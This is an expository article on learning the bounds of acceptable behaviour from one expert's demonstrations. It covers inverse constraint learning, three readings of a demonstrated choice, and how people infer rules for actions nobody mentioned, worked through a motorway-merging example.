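# Learning the bounds of acceptable behaviour from one expert's demonstrations

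## What a learner tries to get from an expert's demonstrations

Learning from demonstration means acquiring a skill, or the rules that govern it, by observing someone who already has it. The learner can be an apprentice at a workbench or a computer program working from a file of recorded actions. Most research concerns the skill itself, such as how to drive, grasp a cup or fly a helicopter about as well as the demonstrator does. A smaller line of work, which has grown mainly since 2018, concerns the limits within which the demonstrator operates. In this work, the learner tries to infer which actions would have been acceptable, including many that the expert never took.

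People usually try to learn limits from an expert's behaviour because nobody has managed to write those limits down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend making toast in someone else's kitchen. The owner would be surprised if the friend broke some plates, but never thought to forbid it. A household robot needs the rule in explicit form. Some limits, such as the maximum torque on a joint, are easy to state, but "don't break things while you work" is hard to express mathematically, and easy to forget because a human helper would understand it without being told. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) adds that a user can hardly program every constraint that a robot should obey across all its tasks. Many limits also change with circumstances. In an example from *A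 Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a car joining a motorway can keep a short distance from other cars in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but needs a longer one in fast, sparse traffic and bad weather. An experienced driver makes this adjustment without looking up the right distances, and probably could not list them if asked.

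Records of competent work are often much easier to obtain. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that demonstrating a task can be easier, more efficient or safer than programming it, encoding it in a cost function or letting a robot experiment. Safety matters especially when the aim is to find limits, because a learner using trial and error finds a limit by crossing it. Learning from an expert's record avoids that, but a good expert's record contains few or no examples of unacceptable action, so the learner has to infer the boundary almost entirely from acceptable ones.

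### Demonstrations, admissible sets and objectives

A *demonstration*, or *trace*, is a record of the situations an expert met in one piece of work and what the expert did in each. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write such data as a list of pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is the situation, or state, and *a* is the action. They stress how little each pair contains. If a car comes to a crossroads and the expert turns right, the learner receives only "turn right". It does not learn that the expert was 80% inclined to turn right and 20% inclined to turn left, or that either turn would have been fine.

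The *admissible set* is the set of all actions that would be acceptable in a given situation. The expert takes one of them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint as a set *C* of forbidden situation-action pairs. The admissible set in situation *s* is then every available action *a* for which (*s*, *a*) is not in *C*. They illustrate this with a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On one particular road the speed limit is 100 km/h, and one particular engine limits acceleration to 4 m/s². Although the first limit is legal and the second mechanical, both appear in a record of driving as values that never occur.

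The *objective* is what the expert is trying to achieve within the bounds, often written as a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise. Putting the pieces together gives the problem that the expert is supposed to be solving. In the notation of Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, somewhat simplified, the expert chooses actions so as to

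maximise the sum of *r*(*s*, *a*) over all steps, subject to *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0 at every step.

Here *r* is the reward, and *c* is a function that is zero or negative for acceptable actions and positive for unacceptable ones. The learner sees solutions to this problem and tries to recover *c*. The *learned bounds* are its estimate of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

Suppose a driver joins a motorway from a slip road 19 times, and each merge is one demonstration. The situation is the traffic in the nearest lane, its speed and the length of slip road that remains. The action is the gap, in seconds, that the driver leaves to the car behind. The gaps range from 1.4 to 3.2 seconds. Drivers on this road share a fixed rule that the gap must be at least 1.0 second, although real rules of this kind vary with conditions, as Liu and colleagues' example shows. The admissible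 set therefore contains every available gap of 1.0 second or more. The driver's objective is to join without needless delay, which is a reason to accept a short gap instead of waiting for a longer one. The learner has the 19 records but does not know the rule. Its learned bounds are a single number, an estimate of the shortest acceptable gap.

### Copying the expert, inferring the aims, inferring the limits

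In *imitation learning* the learner tries to do what the expert did. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats the record as a set of worked examples and fits a function that takes a situation and returns an action. Trained on the 19 merges, it would produce gaps much like the driver's, which is enough for many purposes. However, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that the program's own actions will lead to. It also lists the averaging of distinct strategies as a separate source of error. For example, a driver may sometimes pull in ahead of a lorry and sometimes drop in behind it. Both strategies are sound, but a program that averaged them would hit the lorry. Behaviour cloning has a more basic problem for anyone who wants to learn bounds. A perfect copy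 of this driver would never leave a gap of 1.2 seconds, but that doesn't tell us whether 1.2 seconds is acceptable, because the copy reproduces only the driver's choice from the admissible set and doesn't show what else the set contains.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the expert's objective. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a change from asking "how" the expert solves a task to asking "why" the expert behaves that way. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting the reward function that observed, optimal behaviour optimises. The main difficulty they identified is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since all behaviour then earns the same reward. For some purposes this ambiguity hardly matters. In *Apprenticeship Learning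 by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng treat driving as a task whose reward is hard to write down, and give an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. A greater advantage of learning a reward is that it can in principle carry over to new conditions, whereas a cloned policy is tied to the conditions of its training. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this advantage, but cautions that demonstrations from one fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined. On the motorway, the method would estimate how the driver trades a longer gap against a longer wait.

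*Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the limits that the expert respects, usually when the objective is already known. Chou and colleagues present it as the complement of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the objective given the constraints. If the expert passes up an action that would have served the known objective better, something probably forbids that action. For example, a driver in a hurry who lets several gaps of 0.7 seconds go by gives the learner a hint about the rule, but not proof, because different constraints can explain the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues observe that if two candidate constraints differ only in situations that the expert never visits, the learner has no clear way to choose between them.

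Much here depends on the assumption that the objective is known. Liu and colleagues defend it as a simplification, since many combinations of aims and limits could otherwise explain the same record. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider it often unrealistic. Human drivers share limits, such as keeping an appropriate distance from other cars, but they differ in route and style, and nobody has written those differences down as a reward. Their method therefore learns from safe demonstrations with various unknown aims. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also use such differences to infer both the constraints that several experts share and each expert's own preferences. A learner with a single expert cannot make that comparison, because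 the driver's 19 merges reflect one person's aims, habits and respect for the rule all at once.

A learner that treats a prohibition as a very strong dislike, rather than representing limits separately, can go wrong when conditions change. Liu and colleagues show this with a small example, and the figures here are one instance of it. Two routes lead to a destination. The shorter one passes through a certain place and earns a reward of 10, the longer one earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer. The learner might conclude that the place is off limits, or that entering it carries a penalty of 1.5. Both conclusions fit the expert's choice, since the penalty would reduce the shorter route's reward to 8.5, which is less than 9. Then conditions change and the longer route earns only 8. A learner that inferred a prohibition still takes the longer route, but one that inferred the penalty compares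 8.5 with 8 and drives through the place that the expert always avoided.

A bigger penalty would have fixed that case, but Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems no reward will work. Suppose the rule limits average risk, so that a driver may take a dangerous shortcut on at most one day in ten. The best permitted behaviour is then a mixture of shortcut and detour. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must give the two routes equal value, so taking the shortcut every day is also optimal. Liu and colleagues leave open the possibility of learning a penalty and then converting it into a constraint, but doubt this would be simpler than learning the constraint directly.

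### False permissions and false prohibitions

Learned bounds can allow an unacceptable action (a *false permission*) or forbid an acceptable one (a *false prohibition*). If the learner settles on 0.8 seconds as the shortest acceptable gap, it falsely permits a gap of 0.9. If it settles on 1.4 seconds, the shortest gap in the record, it falsely prohibits a gap of 1.2. If the true limit varied with conditions, a single learned limit could produce both errors, permitting gaps that are too short in fast traffic and prohibiting acceptable gaps in slow traffic.

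The two errors are rarely equally serious. Acting on a false permission can cause irreversible harm, and part of it may fall on people who had no say, such as the driver behind. Chou and colleagues make this point about autonomous vehicles, which must avoid collisions outright rather than weigh them against other goals. A program can also be expected to act on false permissions more often than their number would suggest, because it looks for the behaviour within the learned bounds that best serves its objective. In the motorway example, that means moving towards the shortest gap it may take. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a similar effect with learned models of how a robot moves, where optimisation exploits the model's errors if they make high performance seem possible. The program can thus spend much of its time in a small, falsely permitted region at the edge of the admissible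 set.

False prohibitions mostly reduce performance. The car waits longer than it needs to, or the robot rejects a sensible way of clearing the table. They also tend to be easier to notice, because someone sees the refusal and can object, whereas a false permission may go unnoticed until the program uses it. But they can still be dangerous. A car that rejects every gap under three seconds may end up stationary at the end of the slip road, where stopping is unsafe.

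Researchers disagree about how much safe behaviour a learner can acceptably forbid. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier methods often forbid everything the expert did not do, instead of only what is unsafe, and that such bounds will probably work badly when the task changes. They make a related criticism of Lindner and colleagues' method, which permits only mixtures of the behaviour in the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this is the largest set of behaviours a learner can allow while guaranteeing safety. Both positions seem right. Permitting more than the demonstrations strictly support requires outside knowledge, such as the expert's objective or a short list of plausible rules, and the bounds will then be only as good as that knowledge.

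The 19 merges raise three questions. The first is what each trace is evidence for. A gap of 1.4 seconds might be the shortest the driver would ever accept, the shortest that happened to be available, or just one that was good enough. The second is how the expert's faults affect the learned bounds. The driver may slip now and then, misremember the rule or be cautious by habit, and the record lists the gaps but not the reasons for them. The third is how anyone can check the bounds before a car relies on them, when the rule is unknown and the record shows almost nothing of what the rule forbids.

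## Three ways to read a demonstrated choice

To decide what a 1.4-second gap is evidence for, the learner needs a theory of how the driver chose it, and researchers use three. On the *sampling reading*, the driver chose one of the acceptable options, and the learner assumes nothing about why. On the *optimising reading*, the driver chose the best option that the rule allows. On the *noisy reading*, the driver tends to choose better options but does not always choose the best.

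A single merge shows how much the three readings differ. The driver sees three openings in the traffic at once: A would mean a delay of one second, B two seconds and C three. The driver takes B. The learner has these delays but has not yet learned which features make an opening acceptable, so it cannot infer that C is acceptable because, say, C is a longer gap than B. What should it infer about A, which the driver passed up despite the shorter delay, and about C?

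### A sample from the admissible set

Decision theorists describe acceptable options with a *set-valued choice function*, usually written *C*(menu), where *C* stands for choice, not opening C. The function takes a menu of options and returns a subset of them. Helzner, in *Admissibility in a Logical Framework*, interprets this subset as the options an agent would judge admissible if offered that menu. Stewart, in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, interprets it as the options that the agent's commitments, such as values and beliefs, do not rule out.

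"Not ruled out" is a weaker standard than "best". Stewart distinguishes optimisation, which requires an admissible option to be at least as good as every other on the menu, from maximisation, which requires only that no other option is strictly better. The two differ when the agent cannot compare some of the options. For example, one opening may save a driver time but make the car behind brake, while another takes longer but inconveniences nobody. A driver who cannot compare the two has no optimal choice between them, but maximisation allows either.

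The motorway rule is simpler because it sets a fixed standard. A gap of 1.0 second or more is acceptable whatever the other options are, so the learner can apply a judgement about an option from one menu to another. Other standards depend on the menu, as in an example from Stewart's paper. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. Bet *f* pays $3 on red or blue, bet *g* pays $3 on red or yellow, and bet *h* pays $1.50 whatever happens. Suppose an agent admits any bet that has the highest expected payoff under at least one possible mixture. When only *f* and *h* are on offer, both are admissible, since *f* is worth just $1 if there are no blue balls. If *g* is added, *h* is no longer admissible, because the expected payoffs of *f* and *g* always add up to $4, so at least one of them is worth $2 or more. An expert with standards like these could accept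 an option from one menu and refuse it from another without any change of mind.

A learner never sees *C*(menu) itself. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, point out that most economics textbooks start from these sets, although an observer sees only one option taken at a time. If a person is indifferent between *x* and *y*, the set contains both, but the record will show one. Helzner makes a related distinction between choosing and merely picking. Someone who takes *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*} because nothing else is admissible behaves just like someone who takes *a* arbitrarily from several admissible options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that a preference may form during deliberation. A traveller who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked arbitrarily between two cities that resist comparison, or formed the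 preference while deliberating, and the behaviour is the same in each case.

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose using repeated choices to get round this. An option counts as a member of the set if the person takes it at least λ times as often as the most popular option, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the driver met the same three openings 20 times and took A once, B 12 times and C 7 times. With λ = 0.5 the cut-off is 6, so the set is B and C. With λ = 0.05 the cut-off is 0.6, so the set also includes A. The analyst has to pick λ, and they suggest a higher value where choices are noisy, for instance under time pressure. They also give a statistical test for small samples and apply it to experiments in which 26 people faced the same pairs of options 20 times each. However, a driver hardly ever meets the same traffic twice. The method also leaves out any option that the person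 never takes, which makes sense for finding what someone considers most worth choosing but not for finding what a rule permits.

The economist Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing gives a reason why an expert would choose in this loose way. People who face hard decisions often settle for an option that meets their *aspiration level* instead of looking for the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that this is more than a low-effort approximation to optimising, because the target is a range of outcomes and behaviour changes once the agent reaches it. In the learning rule that the paper studies, an agent tries neglected actions until one meets the level, then sticks with it.

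The aspiration level is the driver's own, though, and can be stricter than the rule. A driver who is content with any gap above 1.4 seconds is sampling from a narrower set than the admissible one. Also, if the three openings had come one at a time, a satisficer would have taken the first that was good enough, so letting A go by would show that A fell short of the driver's own standard, though perhaps not of the rule.

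Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, turned the theory into a machine-learning method. They define an aspiration by a set of weights on different kinds of cost, a start and end time, and a threshold that the weighted cost between those times must be below. Each demonstrator has a set of aspirations, and behaviour is acceptable if it meets them all. The set can change with the weather, or as the demonstrator gains experience or gets tired. In their example, a novice steering a simulated lunar lander may be satisfied with any landing that isn't a crash, however slow or jerky.

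The method does not try to learn the aspirations. It relies on a theorem: behaviour that does at least as well as a demonstration on every cost feature is acceptable to the demonstrator. The proof is short. If the new behaviour has no more of any cost than the demonstration, and no weight is negative, then its weighted cost cannot be higher. The demonstration was below every threshold, since the demonstrator found it acceptable, so the new behaviour is below them too. During training, the program reduces a quantity called subdominance, which for one demonstration is the sum over all cost features *k* of

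max(0, α*ₖ* × (*fₖ*(new) − *fₖ*(demonstration)) + 1).

Here *fₖ* is the amount of cost *k*, and α*ₖ* is a positive number. The sum reaches zero only when each cost is at least 1/α*ₖ* lower for the program than for the demonstration.

Suppose a demonstrated merge caused a four-second delay and made the car behind brake at 0.5 m/s². A merge with three seconds of delay and braking of 0.3 m/s² is then acceptable to this driver, whatever weight the driver puts on each. The theorem does not determine whether a merge with two seconds of delay and braking of 0.8 m/s² is acceptable. So the method finds behaviour well inside the admissible set but does not find the edge. It also requires the driver's total cost to be a weighted sum of the listed features, or of increasing functions of them. If the driver also cares about signalling before moving over, and signalling is not on the list, a merge can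 beat the demonstration on every listed feature and still be unacceptable.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 100 mostly poor demonstrations of each. The score was how often the program's behaviour met the theorem's condition against a demonstration, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration met it against another. The main online version of the method scored above 1 on all five tasks, from 1.03 for the lunar lander to 2.64 for the pole. Behaviour cloning scored 0 on three tasks, 0.19 on a fourth and 8.73 on the fifth. GAIL, which trains a program until a second program cannot reliably tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, scored 6.40 on one task and 0 on two others. The new method was therefore more consistent than its rivals, though they sometimes scored much higher.

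When the demonstrations came from human players of the lunar lander game, whose average score was 173, the same online version averaged 193 and behaviour cloning averaged −75. The new method's four other versions also scored lower than the humans. Throughout, behaviour counts as acceptable if it passes the theorem's test on features that the researchers listed, and they did not ask the players what they would accept.

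*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a learner can get from the sampling reading in general. It assumes that every question has a set of correct answers and that the demonstrator always gives one of them, picked in any way. The learner starts with a finite list of possible rules for what counts as correct, and has to produce one correct answer to each new question. For a fixed error rate, the paper's procedure needs a number of demonstrations that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rules. The usual approach, fitting the demonstrator's choices by maximum likelihood, can fail here because it requires learning how the demonstrator picks among correct answers as well as the rule, and a single rule is compatible with an enormous number of ways of picking.

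A learner without a short list of rules can be much worse off. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers and two possible cases. In the first case, answer 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the second, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner who sees every correct answer to one question knows which case it is in, and can give the same correct answer from then on. But if the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s and can't tell which case it is in, however many demonstrations it sees. Even this learner only has to find one correct answer to each question, which is easier than finding the bounds of what is correct.

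In the merge example, a learner who uses the sampling reading concludes that B is acceptable and learns nothing about A or C. The conclusion is weak, but it assumes only that the driver did something acceptable. The sampling reading suits work in which many options are equally good, or in which the expert stops looking after finding an acceptable one.

### The best option the bounds allow

The optimising reading assumes far more about the driver, namely that they wanted the least delay the rule allows. A was available and would have meant less delay than B, so the driver would have taken it if it had been acceptable. The learner can therefore conclude that A is forbidden. Nothing follows about C, because a driver who minimises delay would pass it over whether or not it was acceptable.

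Chou and colleagues state this for whole trajectories. Let ξ* be the demonstrated trajectory and *c*(ξ*) its cost. Then every trajectory ξ must be unsafe if

*c*(ξ) < *c*(ξ*) and ξ obeys all the constraints that the learner already knows.

The second condition keeps the learner from mistaking physical limits for part of the rule. A car that could change speed instantly would merge with less delay, but the absence of such merges from the record is not evidence about which gaps are acceptable. When constraints apply moment by moment, a safe demonstration shows that every point it passes through is safe. A trajectory that would have met the expert's goal better, but that the expert avoided, gives less precise evidence, because the learner knows only that it is unsafe somewhere.

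This reading is attractive because it provides evidence about forbidden actions even though the demonstrations contain no examples of them. It is most convincing when the objective is simple. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) justifies assuming a known reward by noting that many robots just have to minimize path length or time. The paper also requires that the known reward not already include a penalty for breaking the unknown rule. It allows demonstrations to fall short of optimal by a fraction that the user sets, and the effects of this allowance belong in the discussion of experts' mistakes.

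The alternatives a learner wants to rule out determine how good the expert has to be. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) assumes only that demonstrations are *locally* optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them without breaking a constraint. If a driver passes an obstacle closely on the left, local optimality suggests that passing any closer would have broken a rule. It doesn't suggest that the right side was closed, because the driver may never have considered going that way. This assumption about people is more believable but supports fewer conclusions.

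The assumption most likely to fail is that the learner knows the driver's objective. Suppose the driver dislikes pulling in ahead of lorries, and A was ahead of one. A learner that assumes the driver cares only about delay will treat this dislike as part of the rule and forbid A. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) relaxes the assumption. It gives the learner only the general form of the cost, and the learner infers the cost's parameters together with the constraint. This helps if the dislike of lorries is among the parameters, but it also brings back the problem Liu and colleagues describe, that many combinations of objective and constraint explain the same record.

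The learner can also be wrong about which options the expert was choosing from. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that these options are implicit in a demonstration. The learner assumes that the person chose from all possible trajectories, and its inference can be wrong if they didn't. If the driver was checking a mirror when A appeared, the learner can't infer whether A was acceptable from the driver's failure to take it.

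### A noisy sign of value

A strict optimiser never makes a bad choice, so a single lapse is enough to mislead a learner who assumes one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the case for a more forgiving model. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features that the learner works with will miss some of what the expert cared about. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann model*, which makes better options more probable without making them certain. If *v* is the value of an option, the probability of taking B from the menu is

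P(B) = exp(β*v*(B)) / [exp(β*v*(A)) + exp(β*v*(B)) + exp(β*v*(C))].

The number β measures how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best option. If the value of an opening is minus its delay in seconds, then at β = 1 the driver takes A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. At β = 3 the figures are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. The scale of β is arbitrary because, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, choices reveal only the product of β and value. If the delay were measured in tenths of a second, the same behaviour would have a β one-tenth as large.

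Pitis justifies using an exponential, rather than some other increasing function, with an argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available, and that the better option is always more probable. Let ψ(*d*) be the odds when the difference is *d*. With three options, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so ψ(*d*₁)ψ(*d*₂) = ψ(*d*₁ + *d*₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(*d*) = exp(β*d*). This shows that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that experts satisfy them. Pitis offers them as requirements on how an artificial agent should choose.

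Jeon and colleagues derive the formula differently, as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution over the choices of someone who falls short of the best by a set amount on average. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β. They call this person a satisficer, but the resemblance to Simon's satisficer is loose. Simon's satisficer may be indifferent between two options that are both good enough, whereas the Boltzmann model always makes the better one more likely.

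The assumption about odds has a well-known weakness, which Pitis also discusses. Suppose a language model picks among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one distinct reply 9%. Similarly, a learner that lists ten slightly different merges behind a lorry and one ahead of it will predict that the driver goes behind, only because of how it drew up the list. Economists deal with this by grouping similar options and modelling the choice of group separately.

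According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods that infer a reward by Bayesian updating still require the designer to set β by hand. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the model assigns to that choice under the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes too high a β therefore quickly rejects the true reward. A low β does less damage, even if the person is perfectly rational. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns people's comparisons of language-model outputs, varies β from one judgement to the next according to how reliable each is likely to be. For the driver, this could mean giving less weight to merges made in heavy rain.

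A deeper objection is that people's departures from the best choice are often systematic. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list loss aversion, framing effects and misjudging very small and very large probabilities, along with satisficing itself. These errors don't average out over many choices as random noise would. A driver who overestimates the risk of pulling in ahead of lorries will pass up such openings every time, and a learner who expects independent errors will grow more confident with each one.

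The Boltzmann model on its own contains no bounds, since it gives every option some probability. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) adds them by setting the probability of forbidden options to zero and dividing the probability among the remaining options by the same formula. The learner can then compare possible rules by how probable they make the driver's choice. Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that makes the demonstrated choice most probable, which is the one that forbids alternatives with the greatest total probability without forbidding anything the expert did.

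Suppose that in the merge example the learner starts by giving A and C each an independent 50% chance of being forbidden, which makes four equally likely rules. At β = 1, the probability that the driver takes B is 0.24 if nothing is forbidden, 0.73 if only A is, 0.27 if only C is, and 1 if both are. These add up to 2.24. The two rules that forbid A account for 1.73 of that, or 77%, and the two that forbid C account for 1.27, or 57%. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following.

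| How the driver picks among acceptable openings | Chance that A is forbidden | Chance that C is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| At random (β = 0) | 64% | 64% |
| With a mild preference for less delay (β = 1) | 77% | 57% |
| With a strong preference for less delay (β = 3) | 95% | 51% |
| Always with the least delay (β → ∞) | 100% | 50% |

The bottom row shows the optimising reading, in which A is certainly forbidden and the learner learns nothing about C. The top row shows a version of the sampling reading in which the driver is equally likely to pick any acceptable opening. The chances that A and C are forbidden both rise from 50% to 64%, because a random pick is more likely to land on B when fewer openings are acceptable. A learner who makes no assumption about how the driver picks has no reason to move either chance from 50%.

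The table also shows why the advice to set β low needs qualifying. A low β is the cautious choice when learning a reward, but when learning bounds it lowers the probability the learner assigns to A being forbidden, even though A is the one opening that the driver had a reason to take and did not. If A is forbidden, a low β therefore brings the learner closer to wrongly treating it as permitted.

In all four rows, the learner assumes that B is acceptable. It gives forbidden options zero probability, so if the driver chose one by mistake even once, the learner would rule out the true rule, however much noise it allows for elsewhere.

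### Which reading fits

If the learner doesn't know the objective, it can't judge whether A scored better than B, and only the sampling reading remains. Partial knowledge of the objective is more common and harder to handle. Setting β low, so that the noise stands for everything missing from the objective, works if the missing considerations vary from one merge to the next, but not if they are constant, like the dislike of lorries.

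Choices among clearly acceptable options can partly show whether the expert was optimising. For example, no plausible rule forbids merging into a six-second gap. If the driver nearly always took the earliest of several gaps that size, the optimising reading is reasonable. If the earliest was only the most common choice, those merges can be used to estimate β. If delay made no difference to the choice, the driver was probably satisficing, and letting a shorter gap pass is weak evidence that the gap was unacceptable. Pitis suggests a similar test of the Boltzmann formula, checking whether the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed.

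The optimising argument works only if A is strictly better than B. If the two are equally good, passing up A is no evidence that A is unacceptable, and the same is true in practice if the difference is too small for the driver to notice. Under the noisy reading, the evidence weakens gradually as the difference shrinks. At β = 1, the odds that the driver takes an acceptable opening are 148 to 1 if it saves five seconds, but only 1.6 to 1 if it saves half a second.

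The motorway driver wants to avoid needless delay but does not time merges to the second, and probably regards most long gaps as equally good. This favours the noisy reading, with forbidden options given zero probability and β estimated from merges where every available gap was long. If the driver saw an opening that would have saved five seconds and let it pass, that is strong evidence that the driver considered it unacceptable, but the evidence is very weak if the opening would have saved only half a second.

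## What the options the expert never took can tell

When the driver passes up a gap, the record at least shows that the gap was available. For most other actions the driver never took, it doesn't show even that. None of the 19 merges has a gap below 1.4 seconds, perhaps only because the traffic offered no such gap while the driver was looking. A learner that has to act must still treat a gap of 1.2 seconds as either acceptable or not, so it needs a rule for actions missing from the record.

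### Two defaults

Philosophers call such a rule a *closure principle* because it completes a list of permissions and prohibitions. *Natural liberty* permits whatever is not forbidden, and *residual prohibition* forbids whatever is not permitted. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, give the example of a parent's rules about play. A child who hears "you can't play in the living room" may infer that playing in the rest of the house is allowed, while a child who hears "you can play in the living room" may infer that the rest is off limits. Some such principle is hard to avoid because, as Gaus and Nichols (2017) point out in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, someone who wants to follow a set of rules but cannot tell how they apply to an action has no way to decide whether to take it.

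Both principles give absurd results when applied literally to an expert's record. The record contains no prohibitions, so natural liberty would permit every gap, even one of 0.2 seconds. Residual prohibition would permit only the 19 recorded gaps, so a driver who had left gaps of 2.3 and 2.4 seconds could not leave one of 2.35. A more sensible version of residual prohibition also permits the gaps between the recorded ones and forbids everything shorter than 1.4 seconds. But the real limit is 1.0 second, so this version still wrongly forbids every gap from 1.0 up to 1.4 seconds.

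Gaus and Nichols mention a cricket match that shows how natural liberty can fail even with a written rule book. In February 1981 New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia, which meant hitting it over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, making that impossible. Officials held that the rules allowed it, but it broke an unwritten rule, and the row drew in the Australian prime minister. A learner who had only watched ordinary matches and applied residual prohibition would have rejected the rolled ball, but also every legitimate new way of bowling.

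### What people assume about unlisted actions

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, tested which principle people use. Participants read about a farm with rules for its mice. Some learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn, and others that mice may not enter either. They then judged whether a mouse may enter the green barn, which neither rule mentions. Those who had learned permissions tended to infer that the green barn was forbidden, and those who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that it was allowed. People who learned one rule of each kind leaned towards natural liberty, but people were less inclined to infer that a new action was allowed when it could do harm.

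The 2017 paper reports a series of similar experiments, but its evidence for residual prohibition is less consistent. In one experiment with 114 people and another with 49, only those trained on prohibitions gave answers that differed reliably from chance. Another experiment, with 93 people, compared training on permissions, prohibitions and a mixture of the two. All three groups differed from one another, but the mixed group was much closer to the group trained on prohibitions (*t* = 2.05) than to the one trained on permissions (*t* = 6.98).

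Stegall and colleagues repeated the test with 80 adults and added a group of 40 who learned obligations ("mice must visit the red barn"). Everyone rated the green barn from 1 to 6 on three questions. The average ratings were as follows.

| Rules that participants learned | Green barn is permissible | Green barn is forbidden | Green barn is obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
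| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

Swapping permissions for prohibitions shifted ratings by nearly four points on a scale that spans five. Obligations had a weaker effect. Adults who learned them mostly denied that the green barn was forbidden, but their ratings of it as permissible were not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5.

The same researchers told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged four to six. After two permissions, 23 of 34 children said the green barn was not okay, just short of statistical significance. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said it was not okay, whereas adults had leaned the other way. The researchers suggest that young children may be more cautious about anything beyond what they have to do, or that the adults'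 answers reflect a Western emphasis on personal choice. The results for children are provisional because the study was still short of its planned 120 participants and the type of rule had no significant overall effect on what children judged permissible.

These experiments show that people readily use both closure principles and switch between them according to the rules they have learned. However, the participants had three advantages over someone studying a trace. The adults knew from the story that the rule book had only two rules, so they knew the list was complete. An older mouse taught the rules, so they could assume that the examples had a purpose. And each example came with the word "may", "must not" or "must". A recorded merge has no such label, so if the driver leaves a 2-second gap, the learner cannot tell from that whether the rule requires a gap of about that size or merely allows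 it. The table suggests that people draw different conclusions about other actions in the two cases. The finding closest to learning from a trace in this literature comes from earlier work cited by Stegall and colleagues, in which three-year-olds inferred a social norm after seeing someone perform a single action.

### How the examples came about

Nichols and Gaus predicted their results from a theory of *pedagogical sampling*, in which learners assume that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative examples. A helpful teacher would list the open barns if only a few were open, and the closed barns if only a few were closed. Some participants reasoned this way. One told Gaus and Nichols that the rules would have included any ban on the green barn. The inference depends on how the teacher picks what to mention, and a small calculation shows how much.

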